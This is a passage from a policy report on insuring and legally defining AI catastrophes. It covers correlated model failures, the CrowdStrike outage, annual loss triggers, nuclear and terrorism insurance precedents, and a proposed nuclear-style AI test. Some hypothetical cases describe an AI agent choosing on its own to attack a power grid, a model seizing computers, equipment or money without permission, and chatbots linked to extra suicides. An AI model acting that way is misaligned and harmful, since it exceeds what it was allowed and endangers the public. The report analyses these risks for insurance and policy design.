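Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Both facts reduce the danger from any one provider. A backup helps in an outage but not with a silent error, because nobody knows to switch. If thousands of companies switched at once, they might also overload the second provider.

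Using different providers may not make losses independent either. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, November 2026) reports that research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen reached this conclusion. Systems that look independent may share hidden weaknesses, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Competition may add to the problem. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Insurance Business) describes a concern that developers who chase the same benchmark scores will make their models more alike.

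### The case that AI is not a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a shared technology whose breakdown could disrupt many companies at once. At a 2025 conference in Toronto, cyber specialists from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that catastrophe modellers usually worry about. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that the specialists had consulted two leading modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence. Both agreed that companies did not yet use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough of their revenue, for its failure to disrupt many of them at once.

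The specialists instead expected AI to make ordinary attacks more frequent and more damaging. One of them, Matthew Berninger, said that if an attacker could now carry out 100 attacks a week instead of 10, this "could start to look like an aggregation". In September 2026, after the firm had become Marsh Re, two of its executives similarly argued in *Cyber risk in the age of AI* that AI speeds up familiar attacks and does not create entirely new classes of them (Cordonnier and Davis, 2026).

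The argument about how widely companies use AI was reasonable in 2025, but it weakens as use grows. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of respondents reported regular AI use in at least one part of their business in 2025, though most organisations were still mainly running pilots. By March 2026, Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) accepted that AI may create new single points of failure. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube now treat AI as a single point of failure and write that thousands of organisations rely on a handful of models.

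Even if Guy Carpenter's specialists were right, single-incident tests would not reflect an increase in the number of unrelated attacks. Ten times as many attacks would cause far more total harm, but no single incident would be any larger.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The closest precedent for the Update case, in which a faulty model update costs 400,000 businesses $1.2 billion, is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many companies had to repair their machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

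The cloud monitoring firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube put the cost to cyber insurers worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

The insured share was small mainly because large companies had high deductibles and low limits compared with their losses. Cover for lost business also usually starts only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and some companies had recovered by then. Small insured shares are normal for cyber losses. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers 1% to 10% of cyber losses across the economy, and 28% of the loss from an average breach at companies with cyber insurance.

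The insured share would probably be even smaller in the Update case, because a $3,000 loss is too small to exceed most deductibles. Parametrix's figures imply an average loss of more than $40 million for each large company affected, which is enough to exceed them.

CrowdStrike's failure was also easier to recognise than an AI model's would be. Millions of screens turned blue within minutes and the cause was public the same day, whereas businesses might take weeks to notice a model's mistakes. A single-incident test would have worked well for CrowdStrike, since one company released one update at a known time.

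Insurers' policies covered interruptions that no attacker had caused, and Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter cited the outage as an example of an exposure they did not appreciate until it caused a loss. In November 2025, another outage, at a major technology provider, caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion of losses, according to Insurance Business.

### What insurers do now

Insurers have mostly responded by limiting what they cover. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a broad AI exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley has for some liability policies removes cover for 39 of 55 AI threats. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Some policies that cover AI still exclude large-scale outages at the company that supplies the model, which are the most obvious way for losses to accumulate across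 many policies.

Policies written specifically for AI have limits of up to $50 million. A low limit caps the payout on each claim but not the number of claims. An insurer with 1,000 customers and a $5 million limit on each policy could owe $5 billion if one model's failure affected them all. The insurer could cap its total payments for any one model's failure, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that insurers will start to do this. But other companies' claims could then use up a customer's cover.

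On 13 November 2026, Visavadia (2026) reported in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* that the insurance broker Aon was concerned about failures at major technology providers. According to The Royal Gazette, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re advises reinsurers to treat AI as a market-wide peril and build in aggregation limits.

Scenario models could help insurers replace blanket exclusions with priced cover. CyberCube sorts AI disasters into six families:

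- legal exposure from a model's design, such as the use of copyrighted training data;
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on;
- bad decisions that an AI carries out itself;
- physical harm, such as a robot injuring a worker;
- attacks that use AI or exploit it;
- failures in the AI supply chain, including outages, flawed models and withdrawn models.

The Update case belongs mainly to the last family, and the Chatbot case, in which chatbots cause 60 extra suicides a year, belongs to the second. Laux and colleagues also warn that AI-assisted programming could spread the same code libraries everywhere, a risk that resembles the Hidden flaw case. Their framework lists what could go wrong but does not estimate losses. They note that an insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and learn that it uses Claude, but cannot easily tell what for. A model failure that would ruin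 a company using Claude to approve loans might barely affect one using it to draft emails.

### Counting a whole year

An annual test adds up all qualifying losses over a year, whether or not they share an incident. Insurers can already buy this kind of protection. Under an aggregate cover, a reinsurer pays once an insurer's losses for the year pass a fixed sum:

payment = year's losses − fixed sum, up to the limit

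A stop-loss cover works the same way but usually sets the sum as a percentage of the insurer's premiums. An industry index of all insurers' losses for the year could trigger payment in the same way. Guy Carpenter's *Cyber 2025* (2026) lists aggregate covers among the products reinsurers are developing for cyber risk.

An annual test avoids disputes over the number of events. In the earlier example of 500 AI claims totaling $200 million, the reinsurers paid between $0 and $180 million, depending on how many events a court found. An aggregate cover of up to $100 million above the first $60 million would pay $100 million however many events the court found.

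However, the cover passes the correlated risk on to the reinsurer. If a reinsurer sells this cover to ten insurers whose customers all use the same model, one bad year could cost it $1 billion. It cannot rely on a good year at one insurer to balance a bad year at another. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found no public product that covers losses accumulating across insurers in this way.

### The Update and Chatbot cases

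Suppose a law kept California's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties, but counted all the harm that AI causes in a year. The Update case would meet this test if lost business were included. It would no longer matter whether the provider released the update everywhere at once or in three regions on different days, because the total would be $1.2 billion either way.

The dates would still matter if the law used calendar years. If the nine days began on 27 December and the losses were spread evenly, $667 million would fall in the first year and $533 million in the second, so neither year would reach $1 billion. Counting losses over any 12 consecutive months would fix this. It would also cover the Hidden flaw case, in which the second year of attacks costs $1.3 billion.

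The Chatbot case passes the test because 60 deaths a year is more than 50, but researchers could measure the 60 only roughly. In the earlier example, there were 260 suicides among high-risk users, 200 of which would have happened anyway. The 260 has a standard deviation of about 16, so the 95% range for the extra deaths runs from about 28 to 92. Even with ten years of data, the range would be 50 to 70 a year. Confirming that a case passes a yearly test could therefore take a decade, and by then the developers would have replaced the chatbots many times.

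A statistical count would also measure the chatbots' net effect. If they caused 100 suicides and prevented 100, researchers would find no extra deaths, though 100 families would still have lost someone because of a chatbot. Legislators would have to decide whether to subtract the deaths prevented from the deaths caused. Subtracting them seems reasonable in a test for regulating a product, but not in one for compensating families.

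### What an annual test costs

An annual test of industry losses gives each company less reason to be careful. If a developer's models cause $20 million of losses a year, preventing them all keeps the industry below $1 billion only when everyone else's losses are between $980 million and $1 billion. In any other year, the developer gains nothing under the trigger by preventing them. Like an indemnity trigger, aggregate cover also gives an insurer less reason to challenge doubtful claims once its losses pass the fixed sum, unless the insurer pays a share of each further loss.

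Attribution is also harder for an annual total than for a single incident. Investigators can study one failure in depth, but an annual total may include thousands of small losses that nobody has investigated. Suppose AI played some part in $2 billion of losses. If one expert thinks it caused 40% of them and another thinks 60%, their totals are $800 million and $1.2 billion, and a trigger set between those figures would be met only if the second expert is right. Investigating a random sample of the losses would reduce the cost of resolving the disagreement, but the experts would still need to agree on what counts as causing a loss.

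The most serious problem is that ordinary losses can add up to a "catastrophe". Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. If losses from everyday AI mistakes were $300 million one year and grew at the same rate, they would exceed $1.2 billion the next. That would meet the trigger even though no unusual failure had occurred and AI had become no more dangerous per use.

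Stop-loss cover partly avoids this because premiums should rise as customers use more AI. A law could similarly set its threshold as a share of AI spending, but a fast-growing industry could then cause larger and larger disasters without reaching the threshold.

A minimum loss for each fault would probably work better. For example, a law could add up the year's losses from only those faults that caused at least $10 million each. The Update case would then count, but scattered mistakes with unrelated causes would not. The US terrorism backstop similarly combines a minimum for each attack with a total for the year.

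Someone would still have to decide which losses share a fault, but mistakes would matter less than under a single-incident test. If a court wrongly split the faulty update into three faults costing $400 million each, all three would be far above the minimum and the total would still be $1.2 billion. The minimum would have to apply to each fault, because a minimum for each victim would exclude all 400,000 businesses.

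## Who declares a catastrophe

A trigger has no effect until someone declares that the facts satisfy it. A court, a public official, an independent calculation agent or the company at the centre of the disaster can make that declaration. Two American programs, one for nuclear accidents and one for terrorism, have depended for decades on an official finding that a disaster qualifies, but no official has ever made that finding in either program.

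| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Room for appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Usually years | Legal, with expert witnesses for the rest | High | Yes |
| Public official | Days, months or never | Can draw on agency staff and secret intelligence | Free of the companies, but not of politics | Depends on the law |
| Calculation agent | Days or weeks | High, but only on what it measures | Fairly high, though one side usually hires it | Usually only for obvious errors |
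| Affected company | Hours, if it wants to | Highest, since it holds the logs | None | A regulator can penalise it later |

Courts are too slow to decide when emergency money should be paid. The jury that found the World Trade Center attacks to be two occurrences gave its verdict more than three years after them. A calculation agent is fast because it has almost no discretion. AIR, for example, confirmed the payout for Hurricane Melissa in nine days. But an agent can only apply the formula in the contract, so if an AI disaster took a form the formula did not cover, the agent would have to report that no qualifying event had occurred.

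The affected company knows the most about an incident, but it also has the most to gain or lose from whether the incident is declared a catastrophe. California's SB 53 still relies on the company, since the 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it. This is tolerable for a report, which places little burden on the developer, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the developer owes compensation or receives a payout.

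A contract can also divide the decision between a measurement and a court. In the escrow design for AI bonds, a measurement triggers a freeze on the money, and a court releases it.

### The nuclear test

The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on paying for nuclear accidents, has a trigger called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To declare one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find both a substantial radiation release and substantial damage outside the plant's site. The statute requires this two-part test, as the NRC has noted, but lets the agency set the numerical thresholds.

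The numbers appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*. They measure dose in rems, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. A release is substantial if even one person off the site received, or could have received, more than:

- 20 rems to the whole body or bone marrow;
- 30 rems to the thyroid or most other organs;
- 60 rems to the skin.

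Contamination of at least 100 square metres of property off the site, above set levels, also counts. Damage is substantial if the accident does any one of the following:

- kills five or more people off the site or puts them in hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury;
- causes $2.5 million of damage to one person, or $5 million in total;
- causes at least $5,000 of damage to each of 50 or more people, and at least $1 million in total.

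The NRC can count probable damage, so it does not have to wait for final bills. Damage includes loss of use of property and the cost of sensible precautions such as evacuation, which makes the rule clearer than California's on whether lost business counts. The dollar figures date from 1968 and are not adjusted for inflation. The $5 million figure would be more than $45 million today.

The release levels are deliberately separate from the NRC's safety limits. A release that reaches them is exceptional but does not necessarily make anyone ill. The damage test then excludes events that hurt nobody.

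Anyone affected by an accident, the plant's operator, or its insurer can petition the NRC for a finding. If the NRC does not expect to have enough information within seven days of hearing about the accident, it must publish a request for evidence. If it makes no finding within 90 days of that request, the accident does not qualify, though the NRC can extend the deadline.

After a finding, the operator and its insurers lose certain defenses, including that they were not at fault, that the victim was careless and, within limits, that the claim came too late. To be compensated, each victim must still prove an injury, its cause and its cost. Causation is often harder to prove than fault.

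### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took until April 1980 to decide that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Too little radiation had escaped to meet the release test, and failing that test was enough to rule the accident out. Government scientists estimated that nobody off the site had received more than about 0.1 rem, a two-hundredth of the test's whole-body level.

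The financial damage was much larger. Families who evacuated lost wages, and shops lost customers. In 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles, plus $5 million for a public health fund. The $20 million is four times the threshold, though a settlement is not a finding of damage and the NRC might not have counted all of the lost business. The Code calls it "extremely unlikely" that an accident could meet the damage test without exceeding the release levels, but Three Mile Island may have come close to doing so, because evacuating causes financial losses even when the radiation never reaches the people who leave.

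The decision probably made little difference to the roughly 2,000 people who later sued over illnesses. A federal judge dismissed their claims in 1996 because they could not show that they had received enough radiation, and they would have had to show this even if the decision had gone the other way. The opposite decision might have helped a smaller group whose claims an appeals court rejected the same year because they were filed too late.

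### Certifying a terrorist attack

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) lists the conditions. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. It must cause damage in the United States, with a few exceptions such as attacks on US aircraft abroad. One or more individuals must have committed it in order to coerce the population or the government.

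Since 2021, the Treasury has counted losses towards the $5 million needed for certification even if deductibles or exclusions leave them unpaid, because the threshold is meant to measure the size of the attack rather than what insurers pay.

Once the year's insured losses pass $200 million, the federal payment depends on each insurer's size:

federal payment = 80% × (insurer's loss − 20% of its premiums in the previous year)

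Only premiums for the kinds of commercial insurance in the program count toward an insurer's deductible. An insurer with $2 billion of these premiums and a $1 billion loss would receive 80% × ($1 billion − $400 million) = $480 million. An insurer with $10 billion of premiums and the same loss would receive nothing. Premiums across the program totaled $327 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), so the deductibles add up to about $65 billion. If the $4 billion loss in the Grid case were spread across many large insurers, the Secretary could certify the attack and the Treasury might still owe nothing.

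### The Boston Marathon bombing

In April 2013, two brothers set off bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Four people died in the attack and its aftermath. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that seventeen months later, the Treasury was still saying only that the Secretary "has not determined" that the bombing was an act of terrorism under the Act. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) found that the Treasury had never told insurers whether it was reviewing the bombing or why it had not certified the attack.

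The Boston Marathon bombing was probably not certified as an act of terrorism under TRIA because the losses that count were too small. *TRIA at a Crossroads*, by the insurance broker CRC Group, says that the bombing reportedly fell short of the $5 million threshold. Health care costs for 1,702 people were projected at about $22.8 million, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023), but they did not count because the program excludes health and life insurance. An attack that mainly injures people can therefore miss the threshold, even though an attack that destroyed only an empty warehouse could meet it.

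The Secretary's silence caused problems for two groups of businesses, according to RIMS, an association of corporate risk managers quoted in Claims Journal (2023). Businesses that had bought terrorism cover could not collect, because their policies typically required certification. Those that had not bought it risked losing their ordinary cover if the Secretary did certify the attack, because ordinary policies generally exclude terrorism. Losses were apparently far below $200 million, so certification would only have changed which private policies paid, without releasing any federal money.

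The Nashville bombing on Christmas Day 2020 caused $200 million to $300 million of damage, according to CRC Group, but the FBI concluded that the bomber had not acted for ideological reasons. The Secretary did not certify that attack either.

### Renewal in 2026

Both chambers of Congress have voted to extend the program from the end of 2027 to 2034. The House version, U.S. Congress' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), passed in June by 373 votes to 15. It would also change certification:

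- The Secretary would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it.
- The decision would be due 90 days after the announcement, or up to a year after the damage if information was lacking.
- A certification would be irrevocable, and an attack that the Secretary had not certified by the deadline could never qualify.
- The Treasury's report to Congress, due every two years, would explain why any attack for which it had announced a review in the previous calendar year did not qualify.
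- The $5 million threshold would rise to $10 million in 2029.

These changes would shorten the uncertainty once a review began, but the Secretary could avoid all of them by never starting one. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) describes the 30-day notice as an existing Treasury regulation. APPA, which represents public power utilities, says the House loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request.

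The Senate passed a different bill in September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). It extends the program without changing certification. The House scheduled a vote on that version for 8 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*). If it becomes law, a future Secretary could treat another attack like the one in Boston the same way.

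### What discretion can and cannot do

The Treasury's discretion, which a calculation agent would not have had, helped when cyberattacks became a serious risk. The terrorism law contains almost nothing about them, but in 2016 the Treasury issued guidance that brought cyber liability policies into the program without waiting for Congress.

Under the law, even a willing Secretary can certify only an attack committed by an "individual or individuals" with a coercive purpose. If a terrorist launched the AI agent in the Grid case and then left it alone, the attack could qualify. If the agent chose the target by itself, no individual committed the attack, and the Secretary would have to stretch the law to certify it. California's definition, by contrast, covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

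The main danger of discretion is that the official does nothing. A minister may not want to declare a catastrophe during an election, or may fear hurting a national AI champion. The NRC has less freedom to stay silent than the Treasury, because victims can petition it and its numerical criteria are public, but silence still counts as a refusal under both the nuclear rules and the House bill.

An AI fund that pays victims would do better to reverse that default. If an independent laboratory found that the measured conditions were met, the event would qualify after 30 days unless the official published reasons for disagreeing. The official could keep a separate power to declare disasters that the measurements had missed. A court could review either decision while the first emergency payments went out. A trigger that shuts down a model should probably still require the official's approval, because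 a false alarm would do more damage.

### Insurers, a mutual and the state

An official's failure to declare a catastrophe does less harm if only part of the money depends on the declaration. Trout and colleagues propose layers of cover for AI. They think ordinary insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry cooperated on standards and data. For larger disasters, they suggest a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

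Trout argues for the mutual in more detail. Developers would have to insure against catastrophes but not routine mistakes. They could not use a captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the risk would stay with that company. A single specialised insurer would have no rivals, so it would not need to lower its prices or safety standards to win customers. The mutual's members would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to check that the others were careful.

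Trout's employer insures AI agents, which is a reason for some caution about how much insurance can do. A mutual of five developers would also have very little diversification, and its members might object to showing rivals how their models work. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* recommends asking which obstacle to insurance each structure removes. A mutual could improve information about the risk, and a backstop could limit insurers' largest possible loss, but neither would stop one faulty model from hurting thousands of customers at once.

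Suppose a developer is liable for the full $4 billion in the Grid case, and that cover has the following layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Grid case | Update case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The developer's ordinary insurers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Next $2.5 billion | The developers' mutual | $2.5 billion | $700 million |
| Above $3 billion | The state pays 80%, the mutual 20% | $800 million from the state, $200 million from the mutual | Nothing |

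Only the state's share needs an official declaration. If the official in the Grid case did nothing for a year, victims could still receive $3.2 billion under the ordinary insurance terms. The Update case would not need a declaration.

### Does a backstop weaken care?

The usual objection to a government backstop is that developers will take more risks if taxpayers pay for the worst outcomes. Trout calls a related problem "charity hazard", where a firm takes less care because it expects a bailout or subsidy.

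One reply is that the expectation of government compensation already exists, because governments rarely let a large disaster go uncompensated. A written backstop can add a premium, a deductible and safety conditions, which an unwritten promise lacks. This is a fair point, but only if the government enforces those terms. The terrorism program is a poor model in this respect because it requires no advance premium for the federal cover.

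Another reply is that a developer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has no other insurance. In a $200 billion catastrophe it loses $50 billion, with or without a backstop for losses above that sum. Such a backstop would barely change its incentives. But if the state paid 80% of everything above $3 billion, a $40 billion catastrophe would cost the developer $10.4 billion instead of $40 billion:

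$3 billion + 20% × ($40 billion − $3 billion) = $10.4 billion

The level at which the state starts to pay therefore matters more than whether a backstop exists. A high threshold preserves the incentive to be careful, but it leaves more losses for insurers and the mutual to cover.

After the terrorism program pays out, the Treasury can recover the money through a surcharge on commercial policies, and in some cases it must collect 140% of what it spent. Under the same rule, the state would collect $1.12 billion for the $800 million in the Grid case. The surcharge protects taxpayers but does little for safety, because it falls on all commercial policies in the program, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism cover. An AI version could charge each developer a yearly fee based on outside safety assessments and collect most of any later shortfall from the developer at fault.

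Supporters also argue that having no backstop could be worse for everyone. Insurers suddenly withdrew from terrorism cover after 2001. Trout and colleagues warn that if they did the same after a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, it could cost several trillion dollars of economic output, though that estimate is very uncertain.

### A nuclear-style test for AI

The nuclear test needs three changes before it can work for AI. "Off the site" becomes anywhere outside the developer, so customers count. The dollar figures rise tenfold, roughly to make up for inflation since 1968. Dose becomes a measure of what the model did, and either of the following is enough:

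- The model takes control of computers, equipment or money without permission, in a way that affects or could affect 10,000 people.
- The model's error rate in live use reaches ten times its rate in tests before release.

Suppose that the faulty model in the Update case made errors in 0.2% of tasks during testing and 3% after the update.

| Part of the test | AI threshold | Grid case | Update case |
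|---|---|---|---|
| Model behavior | Unauthorized control, or ten times the tested error rate | Met through control of the grid | Met, at 15 times the tested rate |
| Casualties | Five deaths or hospital stays within 30 days | Met, with 70 deaths | Not met |
| Loss | $25 million for one victim, or $50 million in total | Met, with $4 billion | Met, with $1.2 billion |
| Widespread loss | $50,000 each for 50 victims, and $10 million in total | Probably met | Unclear, since the average is only $3,000 |
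| Result | Behavior plus any one kind of damage | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The Grid case would be easy to decide, because utilities could confirm the blackout and hospitals could confirm five deaths within days. Investigators would still need the agent's logs to show that the agent caused the blackout.

The Update case qualifies only because of the error rate. If the behavior test covered only unauthorized control, the faulty update would resemble Three Mile Island, with large losses but too small a "dose". Including the error rate covers silent faults, but a developer could cheat by overstating the rate before release. If it reported 1%, it would not meet the test until the rate reached 10%. An outside laboratory would therefore have to measure both the pre-release rate and the later one on the same kinds of task.

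Changing who counts as "off the site" could also reverse the result. People who live near a reactor have no contract with its operator, whereas the 400,000 businesses chose to use the model. If the test excluded customers, almost none of the $1.2 billion would count.

A finding would help those businesses more than the victims of the Grid case, because a business with a $3,000 claim cannot afford an expert to prove that the developer was careless. But their contracts may limit what the developer owes them, perhaps to a few months' fees. The law would have to override those limits as well as the defense that the developer was not at fault, or the businesses could still recover very little.
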